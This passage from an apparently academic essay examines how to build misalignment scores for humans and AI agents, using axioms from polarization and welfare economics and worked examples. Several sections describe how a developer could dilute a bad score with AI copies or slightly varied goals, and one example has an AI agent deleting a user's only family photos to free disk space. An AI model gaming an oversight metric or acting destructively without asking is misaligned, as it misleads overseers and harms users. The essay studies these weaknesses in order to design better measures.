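| Human–AI pairs only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anonymity, and any response to conflict among humans |

Counting distinct goals means averaging conflict over pairs of different goals, however many agents hold each one. Adding exact copies then leaves the score unchanged, but the score is also the same whether there is one dissenter or 500. The method also violates monotonicity. Suppose one of the 1,000 humans adopts a variant goal that conflicts at 0.1 with the other humans' goal and still conflicts totally with the AI's. No conflict value has fallen and some have risen, but the average over the three goals is 0.7, down from 1. A developer could lower the score in this way by giving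 each of 99 copies a slightly different goal. If the variants conflict at 0.1 with each other and totally with one human's goal, the score for that human and the copies is 0.12.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops a graded version of the idea, in which similar items share some of their weight, so that near-copies add little. The method needs a distance between items, and conflict values do not provide one. An agent without a goal has zero conflict with each of two enemies, but if conflict were a distance, the enemies would then have zero conflict with each other too. An analyst would therefore need a separate measure of how similar two goals are. The paper's examples include the tasks in a benchmark and the questions in a voting advice tool, which resemble the issues in a misalignment score more than its agents. Duplicated issues distort the score. In the shopping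 example, listing groceries twice lowers it from 0.26 to 0.20.

With fixed shares, the analyst chooses the human group or the AI group with probability one half each, then picks a member of that group at random, with replacement. Members of the same group still count equally. Running more copies of the same AI no longer changes the score, and a lone AI still receives half the draws. However, anonymity between the groups is lost, so swapping a human's position with an AI's can change the score. If one human among 1,000 is in total conflict with everyone else and the AI sides with the majority, the score is about 0.001. If the AI is the dissenter instead and all the humans agree, the score is 0.5.

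Kierans and colleagues advise against this kind of unequal sampling on grounds of fairness. Their concern is reasonable, since someone has to choose the shares, and a company could argue for a split that favored its product. But equal sampling is fair only if every agent on the list has an equal claim to be there. Kierans and colleagues also warn against artificially scaling up part of the population, which is what a developer does by running 99 copies of an AI.

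Scoring only human–AI pairs avoids choosing shares, satisfies replication invariance, and comes closest to measuring what developers usually want to know. It counts disputes among humans only through the AI's position in them. If the humans divide evenly between two exclusive goals, an AI that adopts either goal scores 0.5, and so does an AI that opposes a random half of the humans on everything. The method also requires classifying every agent as human or AI. In the shopping example, the score is 0.28 if the retailer counts as human, 0.30 if it counts as an AI, and 0.39 if the analyst leaves it out.

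Developers could still dilute a bad result under either of the last two methods. Suppose 1,000 like-minded humans face one hostile AI, and a developer adds 99 copies of an AI that shares the humans' goals. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.01 with fixed shares and from 1 to 0.01 with human–AI pairs, even though the hostile system has not changed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Under a similar rule for AIs, the 99 friendly copies would together count as one AI, and the two scores would be 0.38 and 0.5. That rule requires knowing which systems are copies of one another, and a developer could try to evade it by retraining each copy slightly and registering it as a new system.

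## Monotonicity: which changes should raise the score

The pairwise-conflict score satisfies the simplest form of monotonicity, since raising one conflict value never lowers the score. But when an agent changes its goal, several conflict values usually change at once, some up and some down. Suppose all goals on an issue are mutually exclusive, all weights are 1, and nine of ten agents share one goal while the tenth holds another. If one of the nine adopts the tenth agent's goal, it comes into conflict with its eight former allies and stops conflicting with the tenth agent. The number of conflicting pairs rises from 9 to 16 out of 45, so the score rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Some readers will find this obviously right, since the minority has doubled. Others may object that the ten agents still hold the same two goals as before. Researchers who study ethnic conflict, income distribution and voting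 have written axioms for such changes, and some of these axioms contradict each other.

### Many camps or two large ones

When goals are mutually exclusive and carry full weight, the pairwise-conflict score is a fractionalization index. *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict* (Esteban and Ray, 2008) lists the changes that raise such an index. It rises when people move from a larger group to a smaller one and when any group splits in two, so it is highest when everyone is in a group of one.

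The main alternative is the Reynal-Querol index of polarization, which the economist Marta Reynal-Querol proposed in 2002. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, give the formula as:

Reynal-Querol index = 4 × Σ s² × (1 − s)

Here s is a group's share of the population, and the sum covers all groups. The fractionalization index is Σ s × (1 − s). The Reynal-Querol index has an extra s in each term, which makes large groups contribute more than in proportion to their size, and a factor of 4, which only sets the maximum to 1. With two groups, the Reynal-Querol index is exactly twice the fractionalization index, so the two always rank populations in the same order. With more groups, they can produce opposite orders. Fractionalization rises from 0.5 for two equal groups to 0.9 for ten, while the Reynal-Querol index falls from 1 to 0.36.

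The table applies the formulas to ten agents with mutually exclusive goals.

| Camp sizes | Pairwise-conflict score | Reynal-Querol index | Distinct goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Ten camps of 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 10 |

When a camp with share s splits into camps with shares t and u, the Reynal-Querol index changes by 4 × t × u × (3s − 2). It therefore rises only if the original camp made up more than two-thirds of the population.

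No score can both rise whenever a camp splits into opposed camps and be highest for two equal camps. If one of two equal camps in total conflict splits into two opposed halves, the score must rise, but it was already at its maximum. Esteban and Ray do not present this as an impossibility result, though it follows directly from the properties they list. The proof assumes nothing else about the formula, so it also covers scores that treat agents unequally.

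A score can satisfy two weaker requirements together: it never falls when a camp splits, and it never exceeds its value for two equal camps. The fractionalization index capped at 0.5 is one example, but it gives every population more fragmented than two equal camps the same score as two equal camps.

The proof also needs an issue with at least three mutually exclusive goals. If goals lie on a line from 0 to 1 and conflict equals distance, no third camp can be in total conflict with both ends. Average conflict is then highest for two equal camps at the ends, and anyone who leaves one end moves closer to the other. The dispute over fractionalization versus polarization matters most for issues where goals have no natural order.

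For such issues, even the simplest form of monotonicity rules out any score that places two equal camps above every other population. Suppose the members of one of these camps hold slightly different but compatible goals, and the camp splits because the conflict values between some of these goals rise to 1 while nothing else changes. A score that never falls when a conflict value rises cannot fall here. The Reynal-Querol index does fall, from 1 to 0.875, when one of two equal camps splits in half. A defender of the index could reply that agents who turn against each other also lose allies against the opposing camp, which may make the main confrontation less severe.

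Esteban and Ray's model of open conflict supports this reply. Each group wants a different outcome, and its chance of getting it equals its share of the resources that all groups spend on the fight. Total spending measures the intensity of the conflict. For G equal groups, total spending in equilibrium is √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.3 for ten. The Reynal-Querol index of equal groups is four times the square of this number. The model also implies that polarized societies should fight more intensely than fractionalized ones but less often, because groups that expect a ruinous fight will accept a wider range of settlements.

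The evidence from civil wars is mixed. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that ethnic polarization helps explain where civil wars occur, while several earlier studies had found no effect of ethnic fractionalization. Esteban and Ray cite a later study by Gerald Schneider and Nina Wiesehomeier, which used different data, looked at the onset of conflict, and found that fractionalization was the better predictor of low-level conflict. Applying this evidence to misalignment requires assuming that agents with the same goal pool their resources. Copies of one AI system might do so, but people who merely agree often don't.

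In the table, the Reynal-Querol index assigns 0.36 both to one dissenter among ten agents and to ten agents who all oppose each other. This is a strong reason not to use it alone as a general misalignment score. It would work better as an additional figure for analysts who worry about a confrontation between large blocs.

### Group size and distance

The Reynal-Querol index is a special case of a model of income polarization that Esteban and Ray had published in 1994. In that model, one person's antagonism toward another depends on two things. *Alienation* grows with the distance between them, and *identification* grows with the number of people who share the first person's position. Polarization is the sum of antagonism over all pairs of people:

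polarization = K × Σ n(i)^(1+α) × n(j) × d(i, j)

The sum covers every ordered pair of groups, n is the size of a group, d is the distance between two groups, and K sets the scale. The exponent α determines how much identification matters. The formula rests on three axioms about populations on a line:

- *Merging*: polarization rises when two small groups that are close together, and far from a large third group, merge at the midpoint between them.
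- *Separation*: suppose there are unequal groups at the two ends and a third group between them, nearer to the smaller end group. Polarization rises when the middle group moves closer still to the smaller end group.
- *Emptying the middle*: suppose there are equal groups at the two ends and a third group halfway between them. Polarization rises when equal numbers leave the middle for each end.

The model also includes *Condition H*, under which the order of two populations stays the same when both grow by the same factor. According to the 1994 theorem, the formula satisfies all of these requirements only if α is above 0 and no higher than about 1.6. When all groups are equally distant from each other, as with mutually exclusive goals, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol report that only α = 1 satisfies a version of the axioms, which gives the Reynal-Querol index.

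If all weights are 1 and conflict depends on distance, the pairwise-conflict score corresponds to α = 0. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, prove that α = 0 violates the merging axiom for any function that converts distance into antagonism. Suppose two agents are at 0, one is at 0.9 and one is at 1, and conflict equals distance. The pairwise-conflict score is 0.65. If the agents at 0.9 and 1 both move to 0.95, the score falls to 0.63, because the small conflict between them disappears and their average distance from the others stays the same. The same move raises the Esteban-Ray index with α = 1 by 31%.

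Whether the violation is a defect depends on what allies do with their agreement. In the earlier example of three competing sellers and a customer, the pairwise-conflict score fell from 0.6 to 0.5 when the sellers colluded against the customer. If we use those conflict values as distances and measure group sizes as shares of the population, the Esteban-Ray index with α = 1 and K = 4 rises from 0.45 to 0.75 because the sellers have become a bloc of three. A regulator concerned about collusion might therefore want some identification in the score.

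Identification also makes the index open to manipulation, because the result depends on who is grouped together. Suppose ten humans who share a goal are in total conflict with ten copies of an AI, which gives an index of 1 on the same scale. If the developer gives each copy a slightly different goal, compatible with the other copies' goals and just as opposed to the humans', the copies count as ten groups of one and the index drops to 0.55. The pairwise-conflict score stays at 0.53. *Polarization* (Duclos, Esteban and Ray, 2004) extended the theory to incomes described by density functions, which suits quantities that vary smoothly. A misalignment score could use that version only if analysts could place goals on a similarly continuous scale.

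### Whole agents and a further property

The 1994 theorem requires antagonism to grow in direct proportion to distance, leaving only α open in the formula. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that this restriction depends on treating people as infinitely divisible, so that a group can be as small as one likes.

If people are treated as divisible, the merging axiom must hold even for vanishingly small groups. Merging two such groups adds almost no identification, so polarization can rise only if moving them to their midpoint does not reduce their total alienation from the large group. This excludes any alienation function that grows at an increasing rate with distance. The separation axiom excludes functions that grow at a decreasing rate, so alienation must be directly proportional to distance.

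Real groups have at least one member, so a merger always adds a definite amount of identification. Under this assumption, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol prove that Condition H alone makes antagonism equal to group size raised to a power α, multiplied by a function of distance. The merging axiom then holds exactly when α is above 0. The separation axiom holds exactly when the distance function is convex, meaning that each further step adds at least as much antagonism as the one before. The axiom about emptying the middle limits which values of α can go with which distance functions. Any convex function works with every α up to about 1.6, and squared distance also allows values up to about 1.9.

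The additional formulas can change whether a score rises or falls. In one of the paper's examples, three equal groups sit at the two ends and the middle of a line, and the people in the middle then move very close to the two ends. Intuitively, this raises polarization. But the Esteban-Ray index falls whenever α is 0.3 or more, because the people who moved are not at exactly the same positions as the end groups. With squared distance, the index rises for every α up to about 1.6.

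Misalignment scores count whole agents, sometimes only a few, so the wider family applies. The axioms therefore constrain the formula less than the 1994 theorem suggested. Conflict values are also capped at 1, and two mutually exclusive goals cannot become more opposed however far apart they move. Antagonism that levels off this way violates the separation axiom. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol point out that an analyst can drop that axiom and keep the others.

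Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, start from a different idea. They define polarization as the least effort that would bring everyone to a single position:

MEC = minimum over y of Σ n(x)^α × |x − y|^β

n(x) is the number of people at position x, and y is the point of consensus. The exponent α again controls the influence of group size, although α = 1 now means each person counts equally. A β above 1 gives long moves disproportionate weight. Suppose 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1, and both exponents are 1. The total distance people must move is smallest when the consensus is at 0.8, where it is 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2, or 26. For two camps of 50 at opposite ends, the total would be 50, the maximum for a hundred people.

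Aranda and colleagues propose a further property, central-split monotonicity, which the 1994 axioms do not imply. Polarization should rise when equal numbers of people leave a central group and move the same distance outward on each side. In their example, a quarter of the population is at each end and half is in the middle. A tenth then moves from 0.5 to 0.4 and another tenth moves to 0.6. The Esteban-Ray index with α = 0.8 falls from 0.53 to 0.44 because the central group has lost members. MEC always satisfies the new property and, if α is above 1, all three of the 1994 axioms, so the four properties are compatible. The pairwise-conflict score satisfies central-split monotonicity when conflict equals distance, and in this example it rises from 0.375 to 0.391 in a large population.

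MEC can still fall when someone becomes more extreme. Suppose 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75, and both exponents are 2. If one person moves from 0.75 to the extreme position of 1, MEC falls from 276.9 to 274.2, because the group of 60 loses some of its influence and one person at the extreme has very little. MEC exceeds its original value only after about 17 people have moved. A regulator might struggle to explain why the misalignment score improved after the first move.

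MEC also requires choosing whether many camps or two large ones should score higher. Suppose we apply it to mutually exclusive goals, measure camps as shares of the population, and count every change of goal as an effort of 1. The consensus requiring the least effort is then the goal of the largest camp. With α = 1, the total effort is 0.5 for two equal camps and 0.9 for ten, the same values as fractionalization. With α = 2, it is 0.25 for two and 0.09 for ten, so the order reverses.

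For an earlier study, 60 polarization researchers rated 15 hypothetical distributions of opinion, and their ratings give some evidence on how much group size should matter. Aranda and colleagues compared several measures with these ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings. The Esteban-Ray index scored about 0.89 with α = 0.8 but only 0.52 with α = 1.6. MEC scored about 0.89 with α = 2 and β = 1.15, and 0.77 with both exponents at 1. The experts apparently gave some extra weight to large groups, but less than the axioms allow. The comparison favors MEC because Aranda and colleagues chose its exponents by searching for the best fit to the same ratings. The experts were also rating polarization, and people may judge misalignment differently.

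### When an agent adopts another agent's goal

Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, study voters who rank a set of options. They compare three kinds of index, all of which give unanimous groups a value of 0:

- *Support-based* indices count the distinct views in the group. The simplest counts how many different rankings occur.
- *Distance-based* indices combine the distances between all pairs of voters, either by adding them up or by taking the largest.
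- *Compromise-based* indices combine the voters' distances from one collective view, such as the view of the majority on each pair of options.

The pairwise-conflict score resembles a distance-based index that adds up distances, except that it uses weights and divides by the number of pairs. MEC resembles a compromise-based index.

Under Hashemi and Endriss's monotonicity axiom, diversity must not rise when a voter abandons her own ranking and adopts another voter's, since she has moved closer to someone in the group. The axiom applies whether she joins a majority or a minority. In the earlier example, nine of the ten agents are on one side and one is on the other. If one of the nine joins the dissenter, the score must not rise. If that agent then returns to the majority, the score must not rise either. The 9–1 and 8–2 splits must therefore have the same score, and repeating the argument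 shows that an even split must have the same score as a lone dissenter. Only the set of distinct views can affect the score, a property that Hashemi and Endriss call support invariance. The pairwise-conflict score violates the axiom because it rises from 0.20 to 0.36 when the split changes from 9–1 to 8–2.

In Proposition 3, Hashemi and Endriss add two requirements to support invariance. Every divided group must rank above every unanimous one, and the order of two groups must stay the same when each gains a voter whose view is new to both. The only measure that satisfies all three ranks groups by their number of distinct views. The proof does not depend on the views being rankings, so it also applies to mutually exclusive goals. Hashemi and Endriss suggest that one could read the theorem as an impossibility result, because counting views is so crude.

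They also prove an impossibility result in the strict sense, Proposition 2. *Strong discernibility* requires a measure to give different values to any two groups, unless the groups differ only in the names of voters or options. No measure can be both strongly discernible and support-invariant if there are at least three options and more voters than possible rankings. The proof is by counting. Three options have six possible rankings, which form 63 nonempty sets, so a support-invariant measure has at most 63 values. But there are 792 ways to distribute seven voters over the six rankings, and at least 132 of these differ by more than names.

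This impossibility is only mildly troubling, because strong discernibility is so demanding that none of the indices in the paper satisfies it, and a misalignment score has no obvious need for it. The monotonicity axiom is a more serious problem because it looks reasonable but excludes any score that responds to the size of the opposition.

Karpov (2016), in *Preference diversity orderings*, gives a narrower axiom that avoids the problem. It requires that diversity not rise when a voter adopts a view that more than half the group already holds, and it doesn't cover switches to a minority view. The pairwise-conflict score satisfies this axiom when goals are mutually exclusive and weights are 1, because the agent that switches loses more opponents than it gains. The Reynal-Querol index violates it. If 52 agents form one camp and 48 others each hold a separate goal, the index rises from 0.538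 to 0.547 when one of the 48 joins the majority.

Even Karpov's axiom needs care when some agents have no goal. Suppose six agents hold one goal, three hold an opposing goal, and a tenth has none. If the tenth agent joins the majority, it comes into conflict with the three opponents, and the pairwise-conflict score rises from 0.40 to 0.47. The increase seems correct, since a neutral agent has taken a side. With all weights at 1, the score is certain to satisfy the axiom only if conflict values behave like distances, so that two agents in conflict cannot both be fully compatible with a third.

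These axioms specify whether a change should raise or lower the score, but not by how much. When one agent moves from the larger camp to the smaller, the pairwise-conflict score rises by 0.16 if the split goes from 9–1 to 8–2, but by only 0.02 if it goes from 6–4 to 5–5. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2013), in *Measuring the cohesiveness of preferences*, characterize a family of measures with a parameter that determines how the effect of one person switching sides on a pair of options depends on how many others are on each side. Someone who thinks the last steps toward an even split matter more than the first dissenters could look for a similar adjustment to a misalignment score.

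Hashemi and Endriss also tested their indices on a million random groups of 50 voters with five options. One index counted distinct rankings and produced only 22 different values. Another counted the pairs of options that two voters ranked in opposite order, added up these distances across all pairs of voters, and produced 660. As the total distance rose, voting rules agreed less often on a winner and voters were less satisfied on average. Majority cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, also became more common. These results give pairwise measures some support because they link total distance to outcomes that aren't part of its formula. The simulations by Kierans and colleagues did not provide such evidence. However, the votes were artificial, and difficulty in choosing a winner is only one possible consequence of misalignment.

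### What comparisons of two options leave out

All of these measures assume that analysts know people's views. But surveys often ask people only to choose between two options at a time, and developers collect the same kind of data to train language models on human feedback. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information about disagreement the totals from such comparisons preserve. These comparisons use pairs of options, whereas the pairwise-conflict score uses pairs of agents.

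The main example has two populations that rank options A, B and C. In the mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the divided population, half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair of options, so their pairwise totals are identical.

A misalignment score can have the same limitation. Suppose the conflict value for two agents is the share of option pairs that they rank in opposite order. The average conflict between two random agents then depends only on the pairwise totals and is 0.5 in both populations. If instead any two different rankings are in total conflict, fractionalization is 0.83 in the mixed population and 0.5 in the divided one, while the Reynal-Querol index is 0.56 and 1, respectively. An analyst who has only the pairwise totals cannot compute either index.

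Ouaguenouni and colleagues classify measures by how much information they need. For every set of options, they record the share of people who would rank each option first within that set. A measure has level 2 if sets of two are enough, level 3 if it also needs sets of three, and so on. They place three existing measures:

- The *agreement index*, which averages how lopsided the vote is on each pair of options, has level 2.
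- *Rank variance*, which measures how widely people's rankings of one option vary, has level 3.
- *Divisiveness* also has level 3. It compares an option's average standing among people who prefer it to some other option with its standing among people who don't, and averages the difference over all the other options.

With 15 options, the agreement index is 0 both when all rankings are equally common and when half the people rank one option first and the other half rank it last. From the first case to the second, that option's rank variance rises from 18.7 to 49, and its divisiveness rises from 5.3 to 14.

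The additional information concerns individual options. In the example with three options, the rank variances of A and C are higher in the divided population and B's is lower, but the total is 2 in both populations. Populations with the same pairwise totals always have the same total rank variance. Every ranking uses each rank exactly once, so the sum of the variances depends only on the options' average ranks, which the pairwise totals determine. A regulator therefore needs more data to find out which AI behavior divides people most than to calculate total rank variance.

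No fixed set size is enough for every purpose. For each level, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two populations that look identical at that level but differ at the next, and they find a measure that requires exactly that level. Asking people to pick the best of three options would provide enough information to compute rank variance and divisiveness, but it would require either more participants or more effort from each one.

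Pairwise totals do suffice under some assumptions about preferences. One is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Another is the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each option a single strength for the whole population and attributes differences between rankings to chance. Under that model, only the mixed population could produce 50–50 splits on every pair, so an analyst who adopted it would rule out the two opposed camps by assumption.

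## Sensitivity to stakes and the choice of weights

Monotonicity concerns how much agents conflict, but not how much each conflict matters. A dispute over lane choice and a dispute over whether to risk a pedestrian's life can both have a conflict value of 1. A score that tells them apart reliably would have to meet three requirements:

- *Sensitivity to stakes*: a conflict counts for more when an agent stands to lose more from it.
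- *Invariance to empty issues*: adding an issue that nobody cares about changes nothing.
- *Visibility of grave conflicts*: when agents are in total conflict over something of the highest importance, the score stays above a fixed level, such as 0.1, however many trivial matters they agree on.

The pairwise-conflict score accounts for importance only through the agents' weights. Using the geometric mean of two weights makes the score less sensitive to stakes, and averaging over issues causes problems with the other two requirements. Kierans and colleagues do not test their formula against these requirements, so the conclusions below come from applying the formula directly.

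### An AI that does not care

Suppose that every agent's weight equals its stakes, which is the most favorable assumption for the score. A human has a weight of 1 on an issue, an AI has a weight of 0, and their goals are mutually exclusive. The geometric mean of the weights is √(1 × 0) = 0, so the pair contributes nothing to the score, just as if the two agreed. For example, an AI agent that deletes someone's only copy of her family photos to free disk space may give the photos no weight. The score would then count it as aligned with her on that issue.

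Kierans and colleagues intended something close to this, since they chose the geometric mean partly because it plays down conflicts in which only one agent cares a lot. In their simulations, an agent with zero weight on an issue is equivalent to an agent with no goal there. This makes sense when the indifferent agent gives way. If one of two friends doesn't mind where they eat, they have no real conflict over restaurants. But an AI that acts without asking does not give way, and its indifference contributes to the danger.

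A defender could reply that the analyst has defined the issue badly. The AI does care about disk space, so it would give positive weight to an issue called "use of the disk". This reply works for this example only if someone has thought of the side effect in advance.

The table compares the geometric mean with three alternatives, assuming a weight of 0.5 means the same for a human as for an AI. Each entry is the number that multiplies the conflict value.

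| Weights | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Maximum | Human's weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1, AI 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Human 1, AI 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Human 0.01, AI 1 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Human 0.6, AI 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |

The geometric mean is very steep near zero. Raising the AI's weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.10 to the mean, as much as raising it from 0.81 to 1, so when the AI is nearly indifferent, small errors in measuring its weight have large effects.

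The arithmetic mean rises whenever either agent has more at stake. However, it gives every conflict at least half its full force if one party cares intensely, including a busybody's conflicts with people who barely notice. The maximum gives these conflicts full force and ignores the agent with less at stake. If the AI's weight is 1, the human's can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the result.

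Using only the affected party's weight comes closest to measuring harm. This requires deciding who the affected party is, which is easy for the deleted photos but hard for a customer and a retailer who can both lose money. It also depends on that party knowing what is at stake. The last row of the table gives the customer's and the recommender's weights on household goods in the shopping example. Using only the customer's weight lowers that pair's product from 0.70 to 0.54, even though the customer loses the money.

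No method of combining weights can satisfy sensitivity to stakes while treating an agent with zero weight as having no conflicts. If the AI's weight is 0 and the human's stakes double, sensitivity to stakes requires the score to rise, but treating the AI as having no conflicts keeps it at 0. Anyone who replaces the geometric mean to satisfy sensitivity to stakes therefore also has to stop treating zero weight as the absence of a goal.

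### Eight issues between a car and a pedestrian

The second case study by Kierans and colleagues shows the effect of averaging over issues. An autonomous car meets an unexpected pedestrian and has to make an emergency maneuver. The car and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding eight kinds of event, but they may conflict over how to avoid them. The car's weights come from penalties in a self-driving software competition held in the CARLA simulator, and the pedestrian's weights are estimates.

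| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
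| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

When two agents are in total conflict over pedestrian collisions, the score still depends on which other issues are listed and whether the agents agree on them. It is 0.70 if collisions are the only issue, 0.21 if the seven lesser issues are added and the agents are in total conflict over those too, and 0.09 if they agree on those seven.

Kierans and colleagues noticed that scores in this case study stayed low even under total conflict. They attributed this to the many issues with low weights and confirmed it by recalculating with every weight at 1. But a high weight on the grave issue alone would not have raised the score much. If the agents conflicted only over pedestrian collisions and both gave that issue a weight of 1, the score would still be only 0.125, and adding more issues they agreed on would lower it further.

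Their definitions do exclude issues that nobody cares about, because an issue must interest at least one agent to be on the list. But once one agent gives an issue a weight of even 0.001, it counts as a full issue in the average, so the score can jump. Adding one such issue to pedestrian collisions would cut the score from 0.70 to 0.35.

The car's weights come from a formula that does not have this defect. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a driving system starts with a factor of 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light. The car's weights are 1 minus these coefficients. Unlike in a weighted average, hitting one pedestrian halves the factor however many other rules the car obeys, and a type of infraction that never occurs has no effect.

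### Dividing by total weight

An obvious repair is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of issues:

overall score = Σ c(a, b) × √(w(a) × w(b)) / Σ √(w(a) × w(b))

Both sums cover every issue and every pair of different agents. Empty issues add nothing to either sum. The car and the pedestrian now score 1 when they conflict over everything and 0.41 when they conflict only over pedestrian collisions.

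The score can still be low despite a grave conflict. Adding a hundred conflict-free issues with the same weights as red lights lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.05. The score also becomes less sensitive to stakes. If there is only one issue, two agents in total conflict score 1 whether they could lose a parking space or their lives.

Kierans and colleagues rejected a different normalization, in which each agent's weights add up to 1, because it made the score depend too much on the number of issues. This happens if the formula still averages over issues, because it then adjusts for their number twice. If two agents' weights each add up to 1, the geometric means of their weights on each issue add up to at most 1. Dividing that sum by the number of issues, m, gives a score of at most 1/m. For the car and the pedestrian, total conflict over all eight issues would score 0.11.

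Adding the issue scores instead of averaging them removes this effect. Total conflict then scores 0.85, and conflict over pedestrian collisions alone scores 0.35. Total conflict scores below 1 because the two agents have different priorities. This lower score may be reasonable, since each agent could concede on the issues that matter less to it. But every agent now has the same total weight, so someone with a great deal to lose on every issue counts no more than someone with little to lose on any.

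### Power means, worst cases and thresholds

Another approach keeps the issue scores and changes how they combine. A power mean of order p is:

power mean = [(1 / m) × Σ (issue score)^p]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives the worst issues more influence, and as p grows without limit, the result approaches the highest issue score. The table shows the results of this rule and several others for the car and the pedestrian.

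| Rule | Conflict over all eight issues | Conflict over pedestrian collisions only | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.21 | 0.09 | Minor agreements hide grave conflicts |
| Division by total weight | 1.00 | 0.41 | Ignores whether stakes are high or low overall |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | Hides grave conflicts more slowly |
| Sum | 1.70 | 0.70 | Has no upper limit |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 | Ignores all issues except the worst |
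| Half the worst score, plus a quarter of the next, and so on | 0.46 | 0.35 | Almost ignores issues far down the order |
| Number of issues above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Separates 0.49 from 0.51 but not 0.51 from 1 |

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, proposes axioms for combining harms to different groups of people into one figure, and shows that only power means satisfy them all. Among other things, the axioms require that the figure rise when any group's harm rises, that a comparison of two situations not depend on groups whose harm is the same in both, and that doubling every harm double the figure. A further axiom, that evening out harms without changing their average never raises the figure, restricts p to 1 or more. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) adds that such evening out always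 lowers the figure for every finite p above 1, while the average and the maximum can leave it unchanged.

The axioms also make sense with issues in place of groups, but the last one needs a different justification. Fairness is a reason to even out harms between people, but it is less obvious why moderate conflict on eight issues should be better than the same total concentrated on one. The best reason is probably that severe conflicts can lead to irreversible harm, which is true of pedestrian collisions but not of every issue.

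For any finite order p, a long enough list of issues can hide a grave conflict. If only one issue in a list of 10 has any conflict, the ordinary average is a tenth of that issue's score. Reducing the score that much takes 100 issues with p = 2 and 10,000 with p = 4. A regulator with a short, fixed list might therefore find a finite order sufficient.

Empty issues don't change the sum, and it never falls below the worst issue score, but it has no upper limit. The same is true of any score that has an issue breakdown and treats issues alike. Suppose such a score is 0 when there is no conflict and at least 0.1 when one issue is in total conflict, however many other issues have none. Eleven issues in total conflict must then score at least 1.1. A score capped at 1 can therefore keep grave conflicts visible only if it lacks an issue breakdown or treats issues unequally.

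The maximum gives up issue breakdown and ignores conflict on every issue except the worst. Breaking ties by the second-worst issue, then the third-worst, and so on produces a ranking that welfare economists call leximin. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, point out that leximin puts a tiny gain for someone worse off ahead of huge gains for people who are better off. Applied to issues, leximin would count lowering the worst issue score from 0.90 to 0.89 as an improvement even if a hundred others rose from 0 to 0.88.

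It is hard to find a compromise between aggregation and full priority for the worst-off. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, examine the view that tiny gains to many well-off people cannot justify a much larger loss to the worst-off person. They show that anyone who holds this view and accepts replication invariance must give the worst-off person full priority. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves a related impossibility without replication invariance. Both theorems concern people's well-being, so applying them to misalignment requires replacing people with issues and assuming that issue scores are comparable.

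A version of Sakamoto's argument adapted to issue scores starts from two principles:

- A fall of 0.3 on the worst issue makes up for rises of 0.01 on any number of issues that stay below 0.25.
- Falls of 0.1 on ten issues make up for a rise of 0.02 on one other issue.

No score can follow both of these moderate-sounding principles and also rise whenever conflict increases on every issue. Suppose 11 grave issues score 0.90 and 1,760 mild ones score 0.10. Under the first principle, the overall score does not rise when one grave issue falls to 0.60 and every mild issue rises by 0.01. Repeating this for all 11 grave issues brings each mild issue to 0.21. Under the second, the overall score does not rise when one grave issue rises by 0.02 and ten mild ones fall by 0.1 each. Sixteen such steps for each grave issue bring it to 0.92, and each mild issue falls once, to 0.11. Every issue now has more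 conflict than at the start, yet the overall score has not risen.

Sakamoto shows that the conflict disappears if the second principle requires gains for a large enough share of the population instead of a fixed number of people. The corresponding rule for issues would allow small increases on one issue only if, say, 90% of issues improved substantially. However, adding replication invariance and a preference for equality makes the principles incompatible again. For issues, replication invariance would mean that listing every issue twice never reverses a comparison, which seems easier to give up than the same property for people.

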